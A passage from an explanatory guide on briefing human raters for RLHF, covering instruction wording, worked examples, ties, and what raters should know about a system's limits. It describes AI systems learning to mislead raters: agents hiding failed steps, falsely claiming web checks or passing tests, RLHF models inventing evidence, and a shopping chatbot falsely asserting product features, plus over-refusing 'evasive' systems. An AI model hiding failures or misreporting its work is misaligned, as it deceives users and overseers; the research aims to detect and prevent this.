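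When a student judged the same pair in both formats, the two results matched only 60% of the time. Most mismatches were a tie in one format and a preference in the other, but in about 12% of cases the student's preference reversed. Some of this must be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always make the same choice when they repeat a task. No group did the same task twice, so we can't tell how much. The pairs students strongly disagreed on were also mostly different in the two formats. A developer who discards "ambiguous" pairs may therefore lose some that were only hard to judge in that format.

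Neither experiment varied the text of the instructions. Röttger and colleagues' experiment did, but it too was about labelling tweets. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to compare the same AI answers under different written instructions. Developers can run such an experiment by piloting two versions of the instructions on their own raters. Until more of them publish the results, much of the advice on wording will be based on cases like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, where several things changed at once.

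### How much to write

The case for detailed instructions is fairly strong. A short definition did not improve agreement among raters in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and OpenAI's raters needed more detail than the company expected. Mu and colleagues first asked for "diverse" answers, then had to explain what they meant and keep adding concrete examples as the work went on. They reviewed a sample of ratings every week to look for gaps in the instructions.

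Instructions can also be too detailed. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for companies that hire raters, warns against breaking the work into dozens of steps, because a long procedure makes it harder for people to get started. Survey researchers have known for decades that people save effort by picking an answer that seems good enough. A rater with a 40-page guide and a few minutes per task will presumably use the parts they remember. Mercor suggests putting a short summary before the full procedure. It would also make sense to put the deciding rule on the rating screen, with a link to the hard cases.

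The writer should also try the task first. Mercor recommends doing a couple of tasks and writing down the steps, which is an easy way to find rules that make no sense when applied to real answers.

Many projects now use one guide for both human raters and AI judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, gave AI judges largely the same guideline as its human raters. It removed the sentences about using AI tools and, for judges without web access, those about searching the web. Sharing a guide saves work and makes the two sets of ratings easier to compare. But an unclear rule can affect both sets, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that either is right.

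### What examples teach by accident

Worked examples show raters how to apply a rule, but raters can also learn things from them that the writer didn't intend. Mercor's guide includes a sample style guide for people who write model answers. Its good answer about photosynthesis is three sentences long, and the bad one is "it's how plants make food from sunlight." The good examples for tone and for avoiding the first person are also longer than the bad ones. A reader could reasonably conclude from these pairs that longer answers are better, even though conciseness is one of Mercor's grading criteria. In the section on clear and inclusive language, the good and bad examples are identical, so they don't show how to apply the rule.

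This is a form of anchoring, in which something a person has already seen influences a later judgment. There is little direct evidence of how strongly worked examples anchor people comparing AI answers, but the risk justifies choosing examples carefully, which takes little effort. The two answers in an example should be about the same length and differ mainly in the quality the rule covers. If the longer answer wins in one example, it should lose in another. A guide that illustrates good refusals also needs as many examples of unnecessary ones, or it could create the same imbalance among raters that OpenAI had in its data.

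Each example should come with a reason, so that raters can apply it beyond that one pair. A rater who reads that B is better because A gives a phone number that only works in the United States can also judge a response that gives a user in Kenya a tax office number that doesn't work there.

A few examples of the mistakes a system is likely to make should help raters more than many easy examples. Ziegler and colleagues gave their human raters about 100 examples, but their system still learned to copy. Skywork's developers gave their AI judges at most eight rated pairs, which they looked up to suit the pair being judged.

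### Letting raters decline to choose

Sometimes neither answer in a pair is better, or the rater can't tell which one is. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark InstructGPT answers of similar quality as ties. Anthropic had its raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, and left out every comparison they marked with the weakest preference. About a fifth of the choices that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected were for neither answer.

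Forcing undecided raters to choose can reverse a result. Suppose that 45 of 100 raters prefer answer A, 35 prefer answer B and 20 can't say which is better. If the developer leaves out the 20, the gap between the answers' scores is ln(45/35), or 0.25 in favor of A. If the developer counts each of the 20 as half a vote for each answer, the gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. But if all 20 have to choose and they pick B because it's shorter, the gap becomes ln(45/55), or −0.20, and training favors B. The best way to handle undecided raters and the best wording of the question both depend partly on the learning algorithm.

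"These are equally good" and "I can't tell" should be separate buttons. A rater who chooses the first gives useful evidence that the two answers' scores should be close. When a rater can't tell, for example because they don't know whether a hotline works in Portugal, the developer should pass the pair to someone who can check. If both buttons record a tie, the reward model learns that a working number and a dead one are about equally good.

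Raters who want to finish quickly may press either button too often. Asking for a short reason discourages this. For "can't tell", raters should name the missing fact, which also helps the developer see what raters need to know.

### Recording what changed

Instructions change during almost every project. OpenAI revised its instructions for InstructGPT's raters as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure, and whenever raters found a passage confusing or inconsistent. Mercor advises customers to number each version of the instructions and record which version a rater used for each task. It also suggests keeping a list of raters' questions and the answers. Clarifications that exist only in a Slack channel are hard for new raters to find, so people who join at different times can end up working to different standards.

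If developers record which version of the standard each rating follows, they can drop outdated ratings or have raters redo them. Anthropic's evasiveness problem shows why this is useful. Bai and colleagues applied their new rule only to the tests, and the ratings used to train the older kind of system predated it. Mu and colleagues also trained a system on outdated safety ratings, and it too refused many safe requests. Raters only need to redo the ratings that a new rule affects. If the rule is about answers that claim to know today's opening hours, for example, those are the ratings for prompts that ask for live information.

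The record should include the reason for each change. Without one, "Prefer open answers to evasive ones" looks like a matter of taste, and somebody may delete it a year later to shorten the guide. They're more likely to keep it if the entry explains that the company's last system recommended therapy to anyone who complained.

### Rewriting one instruction

Cox also describes the leaked instructions for Project Lily, OpenAI's 2026 review of ChatGPT's replies to real users. One guide defines an excellent response as one that reflects the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique several responses. The guide tells them to escalate anything that raises safety concerns or contains personal information. Other documents show that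 OpenAI wants the work to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as a person.

Parts of this address problems from earlier projects. Writing the summary first makes raters decide what the question was before they judge the answers. It also helps a reviewer tell whether a rater misread the prompt or just had different taste. Raters sometimes also see a note about the user, which may include where the user lives. That could have prevented the hotline mistake.

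"Appropriately warm" is harder to apply. Warmth and flattery can look very similar, and GPT-4o's expert testers noticed that its tone had changed without identifying the sycophancy. OpenAI may well define the phrase elsewhere in its guides, but a rater who had only that sentence would have to decide how much warmth is appropriate and what to do when the warmer answer is less accurate.

Suppose, then, that a developer's first draft reads: "Prefer the answer that is accurate, helpful and appropriately warm." A usable version might be:

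> 1. Compare accuracy first. If one answer contains a mistake that could change what the user does, choose the other. Praise counts as a claim, so calling a plan good with no reason to think so is a mistake.
> 2. If neither answer contains such a mistake, choose the one that does more of what the user asked for.
> 3. If they are still tied, choose the warmer one. Warmth means showing an understanding of the user's situation, which doesn't require agreeing with them.
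> 4. If they are tied on warmth too, mark "equal". If the choice depends on a fact you can't find, mark "can't tell" and write down what you would need to know.

A user might write, "I've quit my job to sell candles and spent half my savings on wax. Good plan?" Answer A says, "What a brave move! You clearly have the passion to make this work, so trust your gut and go all in." Answer B says, "Congratulations on getting started. Before you spend the other half, check the numbers. If a candle sells for £12 and costs you £5 to make, you'd need to sell 200 a month to cover rent of £1,400."

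Under the first draft, many raters could pick A because it's warmer, contains no obvious factual error, and might seem like the encouragement that someone who has just quit their job needs. Under the rewritten version, A fails at the first step because it tells the user to risk the rest of their savings without giving any reason to expect success. B doesn't do this, so it wins.

The new version, like Anthropic's "harmless", needs checking for easy ways to score well without being a good answer. An answer that never praises anything can't break the rule about praise, so a careless rater might reward coldness. A second worked example can guard against this. A student sends in a correct proof and asks whether it works. One answer reads, "Yes, it's correct, and using symmetry in the second step was a neat idea." The other reads, "The proof appears adequate, though all proofs should be reviewed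 carefully." The first answer passes the first step because its praise is true and comes with a reason. It wins at the second step because it is the only one that gives a plain reply to the student's plain question.

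## Telling raters what the system can and cannot do

Telling raters to reject answers with serious mistakes only works if they can recognize the mistakes. When they don't know enough about the system to do so, as with "Nine o'clock" in the pharmacy example, training rewards answers that merely look good.

### Three kinds of limit

Some limits are gaps in what the system has learned. If a user asks when a small town's swimming pool opened, the system might answer "1964" without having learned the date. A rater who doesn't know the date will probably prefer this to an answer that expresses uncertainty, and enough of these choices will train the system to present guesses as facts.

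Depending on the product and the task, the system may also be unable to browse the web, remember earlier conversations or run code. It can still write, "I've checked the pharmacy's website, and it closes at nine." To a rater who assumes the system can browse, this looks better than "Nine o'clock" because it seems to have evidence behind it. A rater who chooses it rewards the system for claiming to have done something it didn't do. The same is true of choosing "I ran the code and all the tests passed" when the system can't run code.

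Sometimes the system can do the work but the rater can't see what it did. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to cancel three subscriptions. The agent cancels two, gets an error on the third and reports, "All done." A rater who sees only the final message will prefer that report to "I cancelled two, but the gym's website rejected my request," so training will reward the agent for hiding its failure.

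Telling raters about a limit helps far more in some of these cases than in others. If raters know the system has no web access, they can reject the claim about the pharmacy's website without checking anything. But even if they know that the system sometimes gets dates wrong and that agents sometimes hide failures, they still need a source to find out when the pool opened and a record of what happened to tell whether this agent hid a failure.

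Raters also need to know the system's limits to judge refusals fairly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check chatbot answers for errors. The instructions allowed a chatbot to refuse an impossible request, but raters can apply that rule only if they know what that chatbot cannot do. A separate group scored the answers' overall quality by their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores more than any of the nine other kinds of error in the study, and factual errors lowered them much less. A rater who wrongly believes that a system can browse the web may therefore mark down "I can't look that up" more than an invented closing time.

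The study also had a category that included offers to do things a chatbot can't do, such as making a phone call. Fewer than 1% of answers fell into it, because the prompts mostly asked for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. That was too few to show how raters treat such offers.

### How a confident tone hides mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors in two answers at a time, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

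| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers found errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. The cautious answers were often shorter and so contained fewer facts to get wrong, which probably explains some of their better accuracy. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so their counts aren't a perfect standard. Still, the difference is large, and the task was close to a rater's usual work.

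The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read both answers and look for seven kinds of error, so it's unlikely that many of them looked up every fact.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a related bias in four public datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Expressions of uncertainty such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain statement, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. The bias was specifically against expressions of doubt, since raters did not similarly favor phrases like "I'm certain".

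The raters may still have been right. Hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues didn't check which answers were correct. But a modest preference among raters can become a strong one after training. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. If the usual formula for converting scores to preferences applies, the plain statement would be preferred more than 99% of the time. The test may exaggerate the effect because it used only the openings of answers, without the fact that should follow.

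People tend to rely on an answer that is stated plainly. In another of the team's experiments, 25 people saw trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and decided whether to rely on the system or look the answer up later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began "I'm certain it's". When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Raters should therefore treat a missing hedge as a fault when the system couldn't have known the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest warning raters about their bias against uncertainty, but didn't test this.

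### Scoring work the rater can't see

Hidden work is harder to study by counting errors, because the rater's score depends on a guess about what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out how such guesses affect training when the rater sees only part of what the system did, which the paper calls partial observability.

Let s be everything that happened in a task and o the part that the rater saw. The rater's belief, B(s | o), is the probability that they give to each possible s after seeing o. If G(s) is how good s really is by the rater's own standards, the rater in effect scores the task by an average:

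score(o) = the sum, over every possible s, of B(s | o) × G(s)

Choices between two tasks then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these scores in place of r_A and r_B. Ordinary training assumes that raters saw everything, so it treats the believed scores as the true ones.

One of the paper's examples concerns an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure with a visible error is worth −1, a failure with a hidden error −5, and not trying 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, a rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent didn't try, scores it 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5. That is higher than the −1 for a visible error, so training rewards the agent for hiding its errors. The two strategies tie if the rater puts the chance at 20%, and at 30% the log scores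 −1.5, which makes showing the error the better strategy.

Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. The system makes raters overestimate its work more, on average, than they would if it behaved as well as possible, so they give it a higher score.

Too much suspicion also does damage. Suppose an agent installs a package that prints nothing when the installation succeeds, but the agent can choose to print a long log that the user would rather not have. If raters assume that silence means the agent did nothing, it learns to print the log. This is called overjustification, because raters underestimate the agent less but its work gets worse by their own true standards. If raters are too trusting and assume that silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation.

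If training prefers a worse system to a truly best one because raters see only part of what happens, at least one of these faults must be present, provided that the same events always look the same to raters. This is because a system's average score from raters equals its true average value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If the worse system scores higher, it must have a larger average overestimate than the best system, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

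Telling raters how a system tends to behave changes what they infer about the behavior they can't see. In theory, raters who knew exactly how often the system did everything, and who reasoned perfectly, would score it correctly on average even if they saw nothing it did. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but it's a good argument for giving raters real frequencies. For example, developers could tell raters that "the agent hid 12 of its last 50 failures" rather than that "the agent may hide failures", which leaves them to guess how suspicious to be.

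A developer could also leave raters' beliefs alone and correct for them afterwards. This requires an accurate model of what each rater believed, and even that isn't always enough. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages, and raters think the two equally likely. The average value is 6 if both kinds of success are worth 6, but also if success is worth 12 with the messages off and 0 with them on. The developer can't tell from raters' choices which is true, and an agent trained on the second set of values might go out of its way to turn off error messages.

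In general, a change to the true values does not affect raters' choices if their beliefs average that change to zero for everything they might see. If no nonzero change that a reward function could produce has this property, the choices determine the true values up to an added constant. In that case, small errors in the model of raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four toy cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training found the best behavior in none of them, and corrected training found it in three, once by luck. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to determine, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what people believe about a few features that matter to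 them. In an early experiment by other researchers, people watching a video thought that a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew this could treat their approval as approval of grasping, which they wanted, rather than of hovering. The method recovers the true values if raters' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that could occur. This result is also theoretical, and Lang and Forré leave practical tests to later work.

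It takes much less work to ask raters what they think happened. In the subscription example, the developer could add the question "Did the agent cancel all three?" with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". If many raters answer "yes" when the log shows only two cancellations, the developer knows that those raters' preferences are based on a mistake. Asking this kind of question matters more as agents take on longer tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on the same theory and points out that evaluators may not have the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did, even when nothing prevents them from looking.

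### What training does with misled raters

Lang and colleagues predicted that systems would learn to look better than they are. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this when people judged systems' answers to questions and their programs. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, using a long passage and the system's argument for its choice. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups judged work from systems before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

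| Task and source of the reward in training | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | Wrong work accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct work barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise didn't come from a lack of effort. Those programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on testing, and some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. When answering questions, the trained system had become better at inventing evidence and at making wrong arguments consistent.

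The experiment's design partly produced the programming result. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the system for passing the two simplest tests available, without using raters' verdicts. But the system also passed new tests that students wrote later. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting systems misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem.

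The systems were small and are now obsolete. Today's systems make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the cause remains, because raters still have only a few minutes per task and training still rewards mistakes they miss. As systems improve, their remaining mistakes may also become harder to find.

### What a plain warning can do

The obvious remedy is to warn raters that the system makes mistakes. A worked example with invented numbers shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of this warning.

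Suppose that one answer is confident and wrong, and the other is hedged and right. Raters who spot the error choose the hedged answer. The rest mostly like the confident one, and choose the hedged answer only 30% of the time. If d is the share who spot the error, the share choosing the correct answer is

d + 0.3 × (1 − d)

If 20% of raters spot the error, the correct answer gets 44% of the choices and loses. A warning that raises detection to 50% would increase the correct answer's share to 65%, enough to win.

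Now suppose the confident answer is right. Raters who wrongly suspect it choose the other answer, and the rest choose the confident one 70% of the time. If the warning raises the share of raters who wrongly suspect the confident answer from 5% to 20%, the rate at which raters choose the right answer falls from 66.5% to 56%.

Before the warning, raters favored the confident answer whether or not it was right. Afterwards they favored it only when it was right, so training can start to reward accuracy instead of tone, even though the warning may reduce the total number of correct choices. The warning raises the share of correct choices by 21 percentage points when the confident answer is wrong and lowers it by 10.5 points when the confident answer is right, so the total rises only if the confident answer is wrong in more than a third of the pairs.

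The benefit depends on whether the reward model can tell the two cases apart. If it can't, because it also lacks the swimming pool's opening date, it learns from the average. After the warning, that average favors hedging if confident answers are wrong in more than about 29% of the pairs, and the system may start hedging about dates it would get right. Making raters more suspicious would also do direct harm, because a correct answer would lose to a hedged one if more than about 29% of raters wrongly suspected it.

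Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran a randomized test of a plain warning on 419 people in the United States, who were members of the public rather than working raters. Each person saw 18 questions with answers that GPT-3.5 had written. Six answers were true, six contained a small invention and six a large one. About half of the participants also saw a warning with every answer that it might contain "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and rating a false answer 1 or 2 counted as spotting it.

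| Answers | Spotted without warning | Spotted with warning | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small invention | 25.28% | 31.76% | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large invention | 48.39% | 57.39% | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| True | – | – | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning helped a little without making people doubt true answers. Detection was still poor: picking ratings at random would have caught 40% of the inventions. In the worked example, a rise in detection from 25.28% to 31.76% would move the correct answer's share from about 48% to 52%, just enough to reverse the result. Most real warnings will probably have a smaller effect than the one in the example, which raises detection from 20% to 50%.

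These people rated one answer at a time, and the result might not carry over to comparisons. A general warning applies to both answers in a pair, and if it lowered raters' trust in each by the same amount, their choices wouldn't change. But in Nahar and colleagues' study, the average gap between the ratings of a true answer and a slightly false one grew from 0.69 points to 0.87, which suggests that a warning could help raters choose between them. Raters who compare answers may already look harder for faults, though, so a warning might help them less. A developer should try the warning on its own raters before relying on it.

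People in this experiment could also press "like", "dislike" and "share" buttons. The warning made them dislike false answers more often but had no significant effect on how often they liked false answers. A developer that trains on users' thumbs-up ratings therefore can't count on a disclaimer under the chat window to reduce how often users give false answers a thumbs-up.

### Naming particular mistakes

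Raters can use a list of known mistakes to decide where to look, which they can't do with a general warning. For example, most raters who had read "This system often invents opening hours" would stop at the system's answer "Nine o'clock".

There is some indirect evidence that lists change overall judgments. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, some people checked answers for a list of particular errors, and their overall scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. The researchers take this as a sign that the list had primed them. But the relationship could partly run the other way, since someone who dislikes an answer may mark more errors in it. In the same research, people shown answers to the wrong question marked more factual errors, even though the facts hadn't changed.

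Raters who give extra attention to the listed mistakes probably give less to others. A rater with three minutes who checks every date has less time to catch a wrong dose in the next paragraph. The system can also learn what raters look for. Wen and colleagues noticed that students often began by searching programs for a few common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. After training, the system made fewer of these mistakes but its programs were correct no more often, so the students' informal error list had become out of date.

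Developers should therefore keep lists of mistakes short, refresh them from recently checked answers, and always ask raters whether anything else is wrong. They should also leave some raters without the list. If those raters find serious mistakes that the others miss, the list is drawing the others' attention away from those mistakes.

It is safer to give raters a list of what the system can't do. "It can't make phone calls" stays true however well the system learns to sound as if it had made one, and raters can apply it in a few seconds. The list should describe the tools available in each task, since the same system may have web access in one product but not another.

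### Giving raters ways to check

Raters who are given only warnings and lists still have to find the mistake themselves. With sources, logs and tools, they can see more of what they're judging, so they don't have to guess.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways of having the same people rate answers. In the first, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw an AI model's notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain. In the third, they followed the project's complete protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. They had to search to check facts and have an AI model run code to check it. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of ratings and averaged its scores across several benchmarks.

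| Ratings added | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With notes on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full protocol and tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each method used a different set of answer pairs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could easily be noise. The 2.1-point gain from notes to the full protocol is less likely to be noise, but that step added both tools and more detailed rules about how to judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tools alone. Raters may also anchor on an AI assistant's suggestions, which is why the protocol forbade them to leave the decision to the assistant.

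Hosking and colleagues also allowed their crowdworkers to search, but the workers still missed most of the errors. Pay and time may matter as much as access to search. A developer who wants raters to check facts should pay them for the time it takes, and could ask them to paste in the page that settled each question. Extra time alone isn't enough. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on judgments from people who had unlimited time to evaluate arguments, and the system trained with it still became more misleading. There are also errors that only a specialist would catch, even with unlimited time.

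When raters can't see the system's work, they need a log generated by the tools, not the system's own account of it. In the subscription example, the log might read "Gym: request rejected", which shows that "All done" is false. A rater with five minutes can't get much from a log of thousands of lines, so the screen should show the entries for the actions claimed in the answer and link to the rest. Where full checks are too expensive, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few ratings based on complete information with many cheaper ones.

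### Showing what happens next

Sometimes even a complete record of the task isn't enough to judge an answer, because its quality can depend on what happens to the user later. Raters then have to predict the outcome, and the answer they are judging can make them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried showing a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

Their main example was a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the product details. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had bought something and found out whether it met the requirement. An AI model played the customer and supplied all the ratings for training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell.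 In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

The researchers then tested the two versions on 200 people hired online. Each person talked to one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
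|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the more honest one. After they learned one fact about the product, their average rating of the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point. This is direct evidence that information can change how people rate the same conversation. The difference in training is weaker evidence for a developer who uses human raters, because none of the training ratings came from people.

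Simulated outcomes can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this does limited harm if the simulator works out the facts without seeing the chatbot's answer, because the chatbot then can't improve its score by influencing the simulation. The simulator still needs good information. For the pharmacy question, it would need data showing that the pharmacy closed at eight in order to show the user arriving at half past eight and finding the door locked. If it made up the hours, the rater would be no better informed. The method suits tasks where the developer knows the facts but the rater doesn't, such as shopping from a known catalogue. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

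### A note for the rating screen

For a system that answers questions about local pharmacies and books appointments, the information might look like this:

> In this task, neither system could browse the web or make phone calls, so treat any claim to have done so as false. Both systems could book appointments. If an answer reports a booking, look for it in the log on the right. Last week we checked 100 answers that gave exact opening hours, and 30 were wrong. Other facts can be wrong too. It is useful for an answer to state a specific limit, such as "I can't see today's hours", but don't reward hedging for its own sake, such as "I may be wrong" on every answer.

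The figure of 30 in 100 is invented, but a real note should give the actual figure, which keeps raters from being too trusting or too suspicious. Raters who are too suspicious can train a system to hedge everything, much as Anthropic's early systems learned to refuse. Raters also need to know that a plain, correct answer is better than a timid one when the system had good grounds for it.

Raters who stand in for ordinary users should rate once before reading the note on what the system can and cannot do, and again after reading it. People in Liang and colleagues' study similarly gave ratings before and after learning the outcome. From the two ratings, the developer learns what users like and what they would like if they knew more, and can train on the second rating.

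Developers should generate the note on what the system can and cannot do from the software settings for each task, not from a guide written at the start of the project. If the system gains web access in the fifth week and raters are still told it has none, they will reject "I checked the pharmacy's website" when it is true. Training would then teach the system to stop telling users where it found its information.

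## Fitting the briefing to raters' expertise

The pharmacy note contains facts that any rater can apply. The wine question is harder because choosing well depends on knowing that alcohol withdrawal can cause seizures. A developer could add that fact to the briefing but can't add all of medicine, so it has to find raters who already know some medicine and then work out what else to tell them.

A rater can be an expert in the subject, in rating, or in using chatbots. A nurse knows about alcohol withdrawal but may never have rated an AI system's answer. Someone with two years of rating work reads both answers to the end and uses the scale consistently, but may know no medicine. A heavy user of chatbots knows that they invent references. A briefing can teach the nurse how the scale works and what chatbots get wrong, but it can't give the experienced rater a nurse's medical knowledge.

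### What subject knowledge changes

Expert and ordinary readers can want opposite things from the same system. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people trained in creative-writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers to choose between short pieces of prose. In each pair, a human writer and an AI system had imitated the same well-known author, and readers didn't know which was which. The researchers prompted some systems with only instructions and examples, and trained others on the author's complete works. The table shows how often each group chose the AI system's text. The figures for prompted systems are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

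| AI text and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted system, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted system, better writing | 27% | 57% |
| System trained on the author, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| System trained on the author, better writing | 58% | 70% |

If a reward model learned from the general readers, it would score the AI text about 0.3 higher than the comparison text on the quality of prompted writing. If it learned from the trained writers, it would score the AI text about 1.0 lower, which would push a system in the opposite direction.

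Style affected the trained writers' ratings. They marked down text that a detection program could recognize as AI-written, partly because of its clichés, while general readers didn't. The trained writers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 for the quality of the prompted writing, against 0.08 among general readers. But low agreement may just reflect varied tastes, and a company making a story generator for the public could reasonably follow the general readers. The trained writers also came from the group that had written the human texts, though nobody judged their own work.

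In emotional support, it matters whether a reply endorses the user's own account of what went wrong and who was to blame, and lay raters seem to miss this. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit users who were upset or wanted advice. The system endorsed the user's account more often when instructed to act as a close friend, and less often when instructed to act as a therapist. Lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. When asked to look for endorsement specifically, a majority of lay raters spotted it in only 60% of the cases where both clinically trained raters had, and reported it in 14% of the replies that didn't contain it.

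This suggests that a well-worded question may not be enough to catch sycophancy. The question would probably have helped GPT-4o's testers, but people without clinical training may still overlook agreement expressed in a kind tone. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether the endorsements harmed anyone. Studies comparing programmers or lawyers with lay raters on the same AI answers are hard to find.

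### Careful reading can pass for expertise

Some of the apparent value of experts comes from the fact that they read the text. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had three English teachers and a changing group of online workers score stories from 1 to 5. People wrote half of the stories, and GPT-2, a very weak system by current standards, wrote the rest. For relevance to the prompt, the teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 and the GPT-2 stories 2.54. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave them an average of 3.44, while different groups of workers gave the human stories averages between 3.46 and 3.71.

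Many workers can't have read the stories properly. When the researchers dropped everyone who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task, they lost about 42% of the ratings. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story. The workers also did a good deal better when they saw a human story beside one of GPT-2's. They gave the human stories 3.49 and GPT-2's 2.70, a gap more than half as large as the teachers'. Developers who ask raters to compare answers already get some of that benefit.

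*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) separates the effects of care and knowledge more clearly. The study compared how subject experts, attentive non-experts, crowdworkers and AI models labelled texts. On texts where the AI models mostly agreed, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. The attentive non-experts did about as well, and the crowdworkers did much worse. On texts that divided the AI models, agreement among the experts fell to 60%, and agreement among the attentive non-experts fell similarly.

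This doesn't make doctors unnecessary, because checking medical advice is different from labelling a text. But a developer that is unhappy with its raters should try giving them more time and clearer instructions before paying for experts. Experts also needn't cost much more. Karpinska and colleagues paid online workers $144 to rate 200 stories and paid the teachers $187.50.

### When experts disagree

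Physicians often disagree about AI answers even when they have written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether an answer met a given criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Little of this came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians didn't agree more within their own specialty either, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

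When a question was ambiguous or left out necessary context, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as for a clear question. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. If a user asks whether a drug is safe without saying whether she's pregnant, developers should tell raters whether a good response is to ask her or to cover both possibilities. This would reduce disagreement only modestly, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

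Raters in other fields have similar trouble with overall judgments. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation, spent over an hour on each comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) had ten raters score steps in making complex molecules. Their agreement ranged from 0.13 for elegance to 0.24 for strategic value, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

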